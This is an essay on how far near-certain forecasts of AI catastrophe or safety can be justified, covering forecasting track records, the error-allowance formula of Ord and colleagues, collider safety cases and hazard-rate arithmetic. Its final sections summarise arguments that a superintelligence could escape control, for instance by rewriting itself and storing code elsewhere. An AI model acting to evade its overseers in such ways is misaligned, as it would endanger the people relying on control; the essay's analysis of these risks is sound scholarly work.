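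AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports mixed results from a survey in which 413 people forecast AI progress in 2025. AI improved faster than the combined forecast on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but public concern about AI grew more slowly than forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a well-known scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, ranked 41st. His worst forecast was for a test of AI research skills, on which he expected more progress than occurred. Someone who expects rapid AI progress can therefore forecast better than most people and still overestimate progress in particular skills.

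### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, but they found one question on which both could give a probability: whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano said less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky said more than 16 percent.

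*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reported OpenAI's announcement in July 2025 that an experimental model had won gold under the same time limits as the human contestants and without internet access. Christiano accepted that this had happened. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, if this were the only evidence. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1.

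Yudkowsky did better, but he had still been willing to accept a probability that made gold unlikely. Christiano had also forecast less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025. That forecast turned out right, as the models that won gold in 2025 all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. But several AI systems got perfect scores the following July, according to *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the same forecast with a deadline one year later would have been wrong.

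Christiano said in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. He also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

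Yudkowsky rarely gave probabilities for his earlier predictions, which makes his record harder to judge. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom no more weight than the view of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky has a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

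Two of the predictions Garfinkel cites were clearly wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite itself and quickly overtake the world. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Yudkowsky also recalls putting the probability of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks this was too high for the arguments Yudkowsky had then, because they assumed a sudden takeoff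 without establishing it.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples. He later explained that he had formed an impression by reading old papers and mailing lists, then used the cases that first came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop an example about an argument from decision theory, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence.

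The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that pioneers will always have a mixed record, and that many others have avoided embarrassing mistakes only by never making big claims. He thought Yudkowsky had been right about something more important, that AI risk deserved attention. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an original thinker without giving reliable probabilities. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, so the two disagreed less about whether to adopt a figure like 99 percent than their tone suggested.

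Another commenter pointed out that both clear misses came from the start of Yudkowsky's career. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology case still mattered because it was so similar to the AI case. Yudkowsky had been unusually sure that a new technology would soon threaten everyone, and he had helped found an organization in response.

Yudkowsky's supporters can also point to things he got right. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticized him for disparaging other forecasters when he had hardly any scored forecasts himself, and commenters on the post brought up these successes. Christiano judged that Yudkowsky's views in 2008 had held up better overall than Hanson's, though not on whether a small group could take over the world.

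Hanson had been confident in the other direction. He expected computers to use CYC, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Large language models proved him wrong. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is roughly how today's strongest systems began.

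Hanson asked researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability, then extrapolated from their answers to a timeline of about 300 years. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, estimated that 20 years of work had covered 5 percent of the distance to human-level reasoning by analogy. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it got nine right. Those puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, but the result is hard to reconcile with a forecast of centuries of further work.

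Yudkowsky joined the discussion and claimed a successful prediction. In April 2022, after forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for a form of AI five years closer, he had publicly asked what their forecast would look like in three more years. He said his question implied that they would move the date again, and a month later they did. One commenter replied that if they hadn't, he could have said he was only asking a question. Another predicted that within three years, the forecast date for general AI would at some point move at least five years closer and at some point move at least five years further away. Both happened, as the median date went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later back to 2038.

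Commenters also found two bets that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds, and in the other he stood to win 20 times his stake, so losing that one doesn't suggest he was overconfident.

### What a few selected cases can establish

A list of someone's failed predictions can't show how often they are wrong, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. A list of only successes has the same problem. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 200 claims at 90 percent confidence, about 20 will be false and 180 true, so either a critic or an admirer could find enough examples to fill an article.

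Selection matters much less at extreme confidence. If the same person had made the 200 claims at 99.9 percent and was that reliable, the expected number of false claims would be 0.2. Assuming the claims were independent, the chance of two or more would be less than 2 percent. Two false claims at 99.9 percent would therefore be strong evidence against that person's judgment, however hard a critic had searched for them.

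Garfinkel's two clear cases don't meet this condition. Yudkowsky called the nanotechnology date his "own guess" and said "probably" about the AI date. The cases are good evidence that he has been badly wrong about the pace of technology, and reasonable evidence that he was too sure of his own team's abilities. They don't show how often he is right when he says he is 99 percent confident. Hanson's misses have the same limitation, because "pure fantasy" suggests a very low probability but doesn't state one.

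### Common beliefs overturned in 2025 and 2026

Several widely shared expectations have failed recently, though nobody had stated a probability for them. For example, experts widely believed that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n × log n steps, according to a note by the mathematician David Harvey (2026). For numbers with a million digits, that is around 20 million steps, compared with a trillion for the method taught in school, which takes roughly n² steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer than n × log n steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

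Tests of AI have also become obsolete quickly. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Anyone who expected the test to last for many years because it was so difficult was wrong, but a low starting score isn't a forecast, and we can't tell from it how many people expected this or how sure they were.

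Armstrong and Sotala used an example from mathematics to explain why AI is so hard to forecast. They argued that people predict progress fairly well when it takes money and steady work, but not when it needs a new insight. Their example of progress that needs a new insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. This was reasonable, and no proof appeared for 14 years. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

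Forecasts of more predictable progress have done better. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when computing power would make human-level AI possible. She came close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she roughly anticipated the huge growth in data centers. But she didn't account for training runs getting longer.

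The table separates the claims that came with a probability from those that didn't.

| Claim | Stated probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano under 8%, Yudkowsky over 16% | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI solves the olympiad's hardest problem by 2025 | Christiano under 4% | It didn't, but several systems had perfect scores in July 2026 |
| Advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2010 | None; Yudkowsky's "own guess" | It didn't |
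| Computers master CYC well before ordinary writing | None; Hanson's prediction | Ordinary writing came first |
| Nobody can multiply in fewer than about n log n steps | None; a common belief | AI-generated algorithms did, in October 2026 |

Only claims with stated probabilities can be used to measure calibration. If experts were 80 percent sure that n log n was the limit, their being wrong was unremarkable, but at 99.9 percent it would be a serious failure. People also tend to remember reversals and overlook the cases where common opinion was right, such as most mathematicians' expectation that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

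### From what AI can do to what superintelligence would do

Nearly all of these predictions were about when AI would arrive or what it would be able to do. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is the closest to a claim about catastrophe. He expected the technology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction unless superintelligence came first. The technology never arrived, so the date was wrong and the claim about its consequences was never tested. The miss is a reason to distrust his dates. It is much weaker evidence against his forecast of what would happen if someone built superintelligence, which depends on arguments about its goals and whether people could control it.

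Skeptics' mistakes about AI's abilities are also limited as evidence. They matter a great deal to someone who feels safe because superintelligence seems far away. Suppose she reaches LeCun's 0.01 percent by multiplying a 1 percent chance of arrival by a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If recent results persuade her to raise the chance of arrival to 50 percent, the overall risk rises fiftyfold to 0.5 percent. She would no longer be 99.9 percent sure of safety, although she hasn't changed her mind about how a superintelligence would behave. Someone who was already certain that superintelligence would arrive, and who feels safe because she expects people to control it, has much less reason to revise her estimate when AI solves another benchmark.

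## When does an argument justify 99.9 percent?

Some claims deserve far more than 99.9 percent confidence. If a billion people each hold one ticket in a lottery with a single prize, each of them can be 99.9999999 percent sure of losing. An engineer can also be more than 99.9 percent sure that the next perpetual motion machine an inventor brings her won't work.

Bob needs to know very little about the lottery, as long as he has no more reason to expect the prize for himself than for anyone else. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the possibility of a rigged draw makes no difference, because a cheat is no more likely to favor Bob than any other player.

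The engineer relies on evidence. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many kinds of experiment for well over a century, and many inventors have tried hard to get around it. Her forecast would probably still be right even if physicists revised the law. Einstein showed that Newton's laws fail at very high speeds, but a dropped cup still falls almost exactly as Newton would have predicted.

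Nobody can divide the future of superintelligence into a billion equally likely outcomes and count the catastrophic ones. Nobody has tested a way of controlling a superintelligence either. Yampolskiy compares the problem to building a perpetual motion machine, but engineers are so sure that such a machine is impossible because a century of attempts has failed. Anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe or safety therefore has to rely on an argument, which may be wrong.

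### Allowing for a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance has to add the cases where it isn't. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

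In the paper's example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is therefore one in a million, which accounts for nearly all of the overall risk and makes it about a thousand times the report's figure.

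Very high probabilities fall for the same reason that very low ones rise. Suppose an argument gives a claim a probability of 99.99 percent, but there is a 2 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and the claim would have a 60 percent chance of being true if so. The overall probability is

0.9999 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.9919

or 99.2 percent. The odds have dropped from 9,999 to 1 to about 122 to 1. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the last term isn't zero.

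If an argument would prove its conclusion when sound, the chance that the conclusion is false equals the chance that the argument has a flaw multiplied by the chance that the conclusion is false given a flaw. For 99.9 percent confidence, that product can be at most 0.1 percent. The table shows the largest chance of a flaw this allows.

| Chance the claim is true if the argument is flawed | Largest chance of a flaw for 99.9% | Largest chance of a flaw for 99.99% |
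|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.125% | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 10% | 1% |

Someone who would be at even odds without the argument can therefore reach 99.9 percent only if the argument has at most a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong. This assumes that a sound argument would make the conclusion certain; if it would justify only 99.99 percent confidence, the limit falls to 0.18 percent. Someone who was already 99 percent sure can reach 99.9 percent with a conclusive-looking argument that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Bob is an extreme case of this, because he would almost certainly lose even if he had completely misunderstood the lottery.

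People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore disagree about how reliable the main argument is and how likely its conclusion would be if the argument failed. Anyone who claims 99.9 percent confidence ought to be able to give both probabilities.

An argument that something is impossible can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues point out that a proof of impossibility sets P(X | sound) to zero, but the overall probability of X can still be positive because the proof may be unsound. Yampolskiy believes that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, but the number of nines he can justify depends on how likely he is to be wrong. He can't settle this by adding a paragraph about it to his argument, since that paragraph might also contain a mistake.

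### How often do arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so they collected error rates from related work.

| Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses of medicine in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
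| Errors in spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% |

These rates measure different things, and many of the errors probably didn't matter. Most of the flawed statistics, for example, came from rounding and copying mistakes. Retractions are a better guide to serious flaws, but they understate them because a journal retracts a paper only when someone notices the problem. Even so, the estimated retraction rate of 0.1 to 1 percent is mostly above the 0.2 percent chance of a flawed argument that someone starting from even odds could allow. An argument about superintelligence would have to be more reliable than a typical published paper in biomedicine, where researchers can run experiments.

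An argument is sound only if its background theory is good enough for the purpose, its model fits the case, and its calculations are right. If each of these has a 99.9 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the argument has only a 99.7 percent chance of being sound.

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model was wrong. The bomb's designers, who were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

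Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how a theory can fail. He used the planet's temperature and the way heat flows through rock to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. He had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about. Neither checking his arithmetic nor asking other physicists of the time would have revealed the omission. A forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet could fail in the same way, whichever outcome it predicts.

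### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the safety reports for particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. That is over a million times the risk they calculated.

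The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they still put the yearly risk below one in a trillion. The experts had missed a flaw but their conclusion held, which supports a high estimate of P(flawed) and a low estimate of P(X | flawed).

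The debate then moved to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is useless as an overall estimate because the chance of an error in the reasoning must be vastly larger.

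Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million to keep the expected death toll to an acceptable 1,000 or fewer. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no argument for a figure that low and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

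Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, objects that people who invoke such possibilities to close down colliders do science a disservice. He has a point, because an appeal to unknown flaws could count against any activity. Ord and colleagues anticipated this with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but it seems just as likely that not dropping it will, so the two risks cancel. Unknown flaws raise the estimated risk of a collider only if a disaster is more likely with the collider than without it. Their figure for the chance of disaster given a flaw was only an illustration, so although the formula shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ is unjustified, it doesn't show that the true risk was as high as one in a million.

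They also applied the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion. A reader who gives the other 10 percent to their estimate of one in a million gets a combined probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

An argument can become much more reliable if other arguments back it up. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If this was wrong, known physics still implied that the holes would keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If the holes were stable and had no charge, they would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

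Suppose each of three arguments would be enough to settle a question, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being flawed. The chance that all three are flawed is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. Even if the conclusion had only a 50 percent chance of being true in that case, overall confidence would be above 99.99 percent, although no single argument is nearly certain. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that all three share a false assumption, and the conclusion would again have a 50 percent chance of being true, confidence can't exceed 99.5 percent. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption doesn't raise that limit.

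### Making a thousand similar claims

Another test of extreme confidence, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Infinite Certainty* (2008), is to imagine many claims of the same kind. He wrote that someone who is 99.99 percent sure of a statement implies that she could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and be wrong about once. He thought that "2 + 2 = 4" might pass this test, but that "53 is a prime number" would not.

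In the blog post *Infinite Certainty*, De Blanc (2008) describes getting a friend to agree to pay him $100 if 7 ever turned out not to be prime. De Blanc then offered the same deal on other numbers. The friend accepted it for twelve primes and turned it down for 27, 33, 39 and 49. He lost when he accepted it for 51, which is 3 × 17, and protested that he had been awake for 24 hours.

The friend lost because he got careless, so his mistake about 51 is weak evidence of how sure he should have been that 7 is prime. Anyone can check that 53 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a person who does so carefully may well be right to be 99.99 percent confident. She might still make more than one mistake in a list of 10,000 such claims, because she would get tired and include some that she hadn't checked as well. It is therefore unfair to require her to produce the list, and better to ask how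 often claims with equally good support are false.

The blogger Scott Alexander used a version of the test in 2015 against people who put the chance of human-level AI within a century at one in a million or less. He asked them to imagine writing a million predictions about the coming century's science and technology, each as hard as their prediction about AI, with at most one mistake. At 25 to a page, the predictions would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*.

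At 99.9 percent, the list has 1,000 predictions, of which one can be wrong, and fills forty pages. At the 99.99 percent implied by LeCun's ceiling, it fills 400 pages, and at Yampolskiy's posted 99.999999 percent, it is as long as nearly 2,700 copies of *War and Peace*. Even the first of the forty pages is hard to write, because it needs 25 disputed predictions about new technology that are all as certain as the one in question.

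Alexander supported the test with error rates from psychology that broadly match the original research. He wrote that people who claim one in a million certainty are wrong 5 percent of the time, and the 1977 experiments found 4 to 10 percent. He also wrote that people who claim 99 percent certainty are wrong about 20 percent of the time, which is plausible given the error rates of 12 to 19 percent at odds of 1,000 to 1. But these rates come from questions with two possible answers, often chosen to be tricky, so they don't apply to every claim made with such confidence. Alexander made an exception for lotteries, where anyone could make a million true statements by predicting that each ticket holder will lose.

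He went too far in writing that a one in a million claim implies only a one in a million chance of having used the wrong model. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, that chance can be much higher if the claim would probably be true even if the model were wrong.

Alexander also cites a LessWrong survey answered by about 1,400 people. Some 80 of them were at least 99.9 percent sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least that sure that there aren't. Whichever group is right, at least about 80 of these 250 people are wrong, an error rate of roughly 32 percent or more. So 99.9 percent confidence was unreliable among these people, even though nobody knows the answer. The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain that superintelligence will be catastrophic and people who are nearly certain that it will be safe, though one group could still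 have much better reasons than the other.

The survey doesn't show whether its respondents had allowed for the possibility that their reasoning was wrong. Confidence inside an argument is the probability the argument gives if it is sound. Confidence outside the argument also accounts for the chance that it is flawed, and only this second number should match how often the person is right.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster gives both an "inside-view" probability of 42.22 percent and an "all-things-considered" probability of 17.42 percent. If the second number is a weighted average of the first and other views, the forecaster's own argument gets at most 41 percent of the weight. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who gives a claim 80 percent based on their own reasoning but 60 percent after considering what their peers think. It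 recommends publishing the first number, because a listener who averages several people's final numbers would count the same opinions more than once.

That is good advice if the speaker says what the number means. Otherwise, a listener who hears 99.9 percent will probably take it as the speaker's overall confidence, when it may only describe how strongly the argument would support its conclusion if it had no flaws.

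### Extreme probabilities are unavoidable

Some people respond to these problems by refusing to give probabilities below about 1 percent or above about 99 percent. AGB, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and has a background in finance, objected that this is partly a habit of language. If people usually stated probabilities in hundredths of a percent, 1 percent wouldn't seem like the natural figure for something very unlikely.

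AGB was responding to the claim that it's hard to be more than 99 percent sure that humanity won't last a billion years. Civilization is about 10,000 years old. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of surviving another 10,000 years, then a 50 percent chance of surviving the next 20,000, then the next 40,000, and so on. Reaching a billion years takes between 16 and 17 of these periods, so the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 100,000. Someone who accepts each step is about 99.999 percent sure that civilization won't last a billion years.

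One commenter replied that almost anything can look improbable when written as a long list of conditions. For example, humanity will go extinct next year only if Alice dies, Bob dies, and so on through billions of people. Multiplying their individual chances of dying would give a number that is far too small, because a single disaster could kill them all. Anyone who multiplies the chances therefore needs to argue that the conditions are independent. Survival could also have a common cause, if people learn to build a very stable civilization. The commenter compared this to early doubts that a computer could carry out trillions of operations without an error that spoiled the result. Each operation could fail, but engineers found ways to correct errors, so the risk didn't build up as a skeptic would have expected.

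AGB answered that the extreme confidence then has to go somewhere else. A billion years is a million millennia, and the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one, given survival up to then. If none of those chances may exceed 99.99 percent, the product is at most

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

which is far more extreme than the probabilities the rule was supposed to prevent. Someone who wants to give survival a 50 percent chance has to be 99.99993 percent sure, on average, about each millennium. This shows that a blanket ban on extreme probabilities is incoherent. AGB added that such confidence could be reasonable, since a civilization that had already lasted 500 million years would have excellent evidence that it could survive another thousand.

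Max Daniel, another participant, defended a weaker rule. If a fair coin is flipped 30 times, the chance of 30 heads is about one in a billion. But if someone takes a coin from his pocket, it might not be fair. Even a 0.01 percent chance that it has two heads makes 30 heads about 100,000 times as likely as it would be with a fair coin. After AGB's reply, Daniel agreed that extreme probabilities aren't forbidden in general, but he maintained that extreme confidence in a model is often harder to justify than extreme probabilities within one. He thought overall near-certainty is most often justified when many different models lead to the same conclusion, such as that a healthy person won't die in the next second.

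Daniel also asked how much of our knowledge would have to be wrong for an unlikely outcome to happen. A collider could destroy the Earth only if physicists were badly mistaken about fundamental physics. A very long future contradicts no well-tested theory, so he was less willing to rule it out. Superintelligence is more like the long future, because neither a catastrophe nor a safe outcome would contradict well-tested physics. This kind of argument therefore can't justify 99.9 percent confidence in either outcome.

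The need for independence applies to arguments for both safety and catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten things to happen, and each has an even chance given the ones before it. The chance of all ten is 1 in 1,024, which would justify 99.9 percent confidence in safety. But if there is a 5 percent chance of a common cause that would bring about all ten, the risk is at least 5 percent. Someone could equally list ten things that have to go right for humanity to survive, and use the same arithmetic to reach 99.9 percent confidence in catastrophe. A long list doesn't show which calculation is right. That depends on whether the probabilities stay near 50 percent once the earlier steps have happened.

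Another commenter on AGB's post guessed that a fairly good forecaster who becomes completely confident about a new, well-defined question is wrong between 0.1 and 5 percent of the time. The commenter's own rate was slightly under 1 percent, including mistakes such as overlooking the word "not" in a question. The commenter still gave less than a 0.1 percent chance that nuclear war or climate change would directly cause human extinction this century. These figures can be consistent, because an average error rate includes claims with much better and much worse support, but the forecaster needs a reason to think this claim is less likely to be wrong than the average one.

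### Yudkowsky's standard and his own estimate

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that nobody should be completely certain of anything. He measured confidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. On this scale, the distance between two levels of confidence is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other.

| Probability | Odds | Decibels |
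|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 20 |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 30 |
| 99.999999% | 99,999,999 to 1 | 80 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

To go from 50 percent to 99.9 percent confidence in a claim, a person needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each additional nine takes evidence about ten times as strong, and 100 percent would take infinitely strong evidence. Andreessen's p(doom) of zero amounts to 100 percent confidence that doom won't happen. Taken literally, it means that no observation could persuade him he was wrong.

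An argument that seems convincing is evidence for its conclusion, but how strong that evidence is depends on how reliable such arguments are. Suppose people would find an equally convincing argument for a false claim 2 percent as often as for a true one. Finding the argument then multiplies the odds by 50, which takes someone from even odds to 98 percent. Studying the argument longer justifies more confidence only if doing so reveals something that distinguishes it from convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong.

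Yudkowsky's reported 99.5 percent is consistent with his rule, which excludes only 0 and 100 percent. It fits less well with *Infinite Certainty*, where he warned that even 99 percent is much harder to justify than people think. By his own test, 99.5 percent means he could make 200 equally difficult claims and be wrong about once. His record can't show whether he is that reliable, because he rarely gave probabilities for his earlier predictions.

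Yudkowsky may not have meant the figure to be that exact. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) reproduces a thread in which he objects to trading such numbers. He calls them "pretty rough log-odds", says he doesn't force himself to think in those terms, and would rather ask which policy would be enough to prevent extinction. One commenter on the post still thought he was overconfident about an AI takeover, and couldn't see why he objected to being asked for a probability.

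If "rough" means that the odds could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, 99.5 percent could mean anything from about 95 to 99.95 percent. The chance of survival is about a hundred times as high at 95 percent as at 99.95 percent. Even 99.5 percent requires a very reliable argument. If a flaw in the argument would leave even odds, 99.5 percent allows at most a 1 percent chance of a flaw. That is five times what 99.9 percent allows and about the highest retraction rate that Ord and colleagues report.

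## Can near-certainty of catastrophe be defended?

People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would be catastrophic rely mainly on three arguments: that a yearly risk adds up over time, that there are many separate ways to fail, and that good outcomes are a tiny share of the possible ones. All three assume that someone builds superintelligence, so at best they support a conditional forecast. *The Problem* (2024), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes such a forecast without giving a probability. It predicts that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe.

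### Risk that adds up over time

Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is about how long software would have to stay free of bugs. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break the arguments of Fridman's podcast guests into stated and unstated premises. In this reconstruction, Yampolskiy rules out a century without bugs partly on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. A superintelligence would also keep learning, rewriting itself and dealing with hostile people, and nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Mathematical proofs about software can't give complete certainty either, especially for a program that can change itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.

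On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that defenders could keep up for a while, but that they have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one weakness. On The Great Simplification he said that nobody has ever made a safe human either. Employees steal data and spouses cheat, but people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one person. He thinks this protection disappears once a machine is far more intelligent than everyone.

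If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the annual risk of catastrophe is a constant h, the risk over a century reaches 99.9 percent when (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ = 0.001, which makes h about 6.7 percent.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Years until the chance reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | About 6,900 |
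| 1% | 63% | About 690 |
| 2% | 87% | About 340 |
| 5% | 99.4% | About 135 |
| 6.7% | 99.9% | About 100 |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant at any level above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, so Yampolskiy is right that it would be a question of time. But even a terrifying risk of 1 percent a year would leave humanity a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 years.

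The hazard may also fall, in which case a risk that never quite disappears doesn't have to add up to certainty. Suppose the hazard starts at 6.7 percent a year, which gives an even chance of surviving the first decade, and then roughly halves every ten years. The chances of surviving each of the next three decades are about 71, 84 and 92 percent, and the chances for later decades keep getting closer to 100. The chance of surviving all of them never drops below 25 percent, so the total risk of catastrophe never exceeds 75 percent.

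A small chance of a lasting solution matters even more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the hazard drops to zero almost as soon as someone builds superintelligence, and that otherwise it stays at 6.7 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe within a century is

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.899

or about 90 percent. If the solution takes five years to arrive, the figure is about 93 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure of catastrophe, a person can give an immediate solution at most a 0.1 percent chance, even if catastrophe is otherwise certain.

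The hazard could fall to zero if researchers found a method of control that kept working as AI improved, or if a superintelligence happened to have good goals and guarded against mistakes better than people can. Yampolskiy says he knows of no proposal, prototype or patent for controlling a superintelligence. The lack of a method in 2026 is a good reason to worry, but it is far from 999 to 1 evidence that there will never be one.

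His argument also moves too quickly from imperfect safety to catastrophe, because proving that the risk can't be zero doesn't show how large it is. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) concludes that we can hope at best for "safer" AI, never AI that is 100 percent safe, and that this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Suppose he is right, and the safest possible superintelligence has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The risk over a century would then be about 1 percent, which may be unacceptable but is far below 99.9 percent.

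*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) discusses the same gap using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can and can't compute. No general procedure can predict what every possible program will do. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people run billions of programs every day without such a disaster. The paper warns that superintelligence might not be safe in practice the way these programs are. The warning is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

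The comparison with perpetual motion has a similar weakness. Conservation of energy rules out a clock that runs forever without power, but not one that runs for a hundred years on a good battery. Likewise, no known law prevents a program from going a century without a fatal error, so the analogy is better support for the claim that a fatal error will happen eventually than for the claim that one will happen this century.

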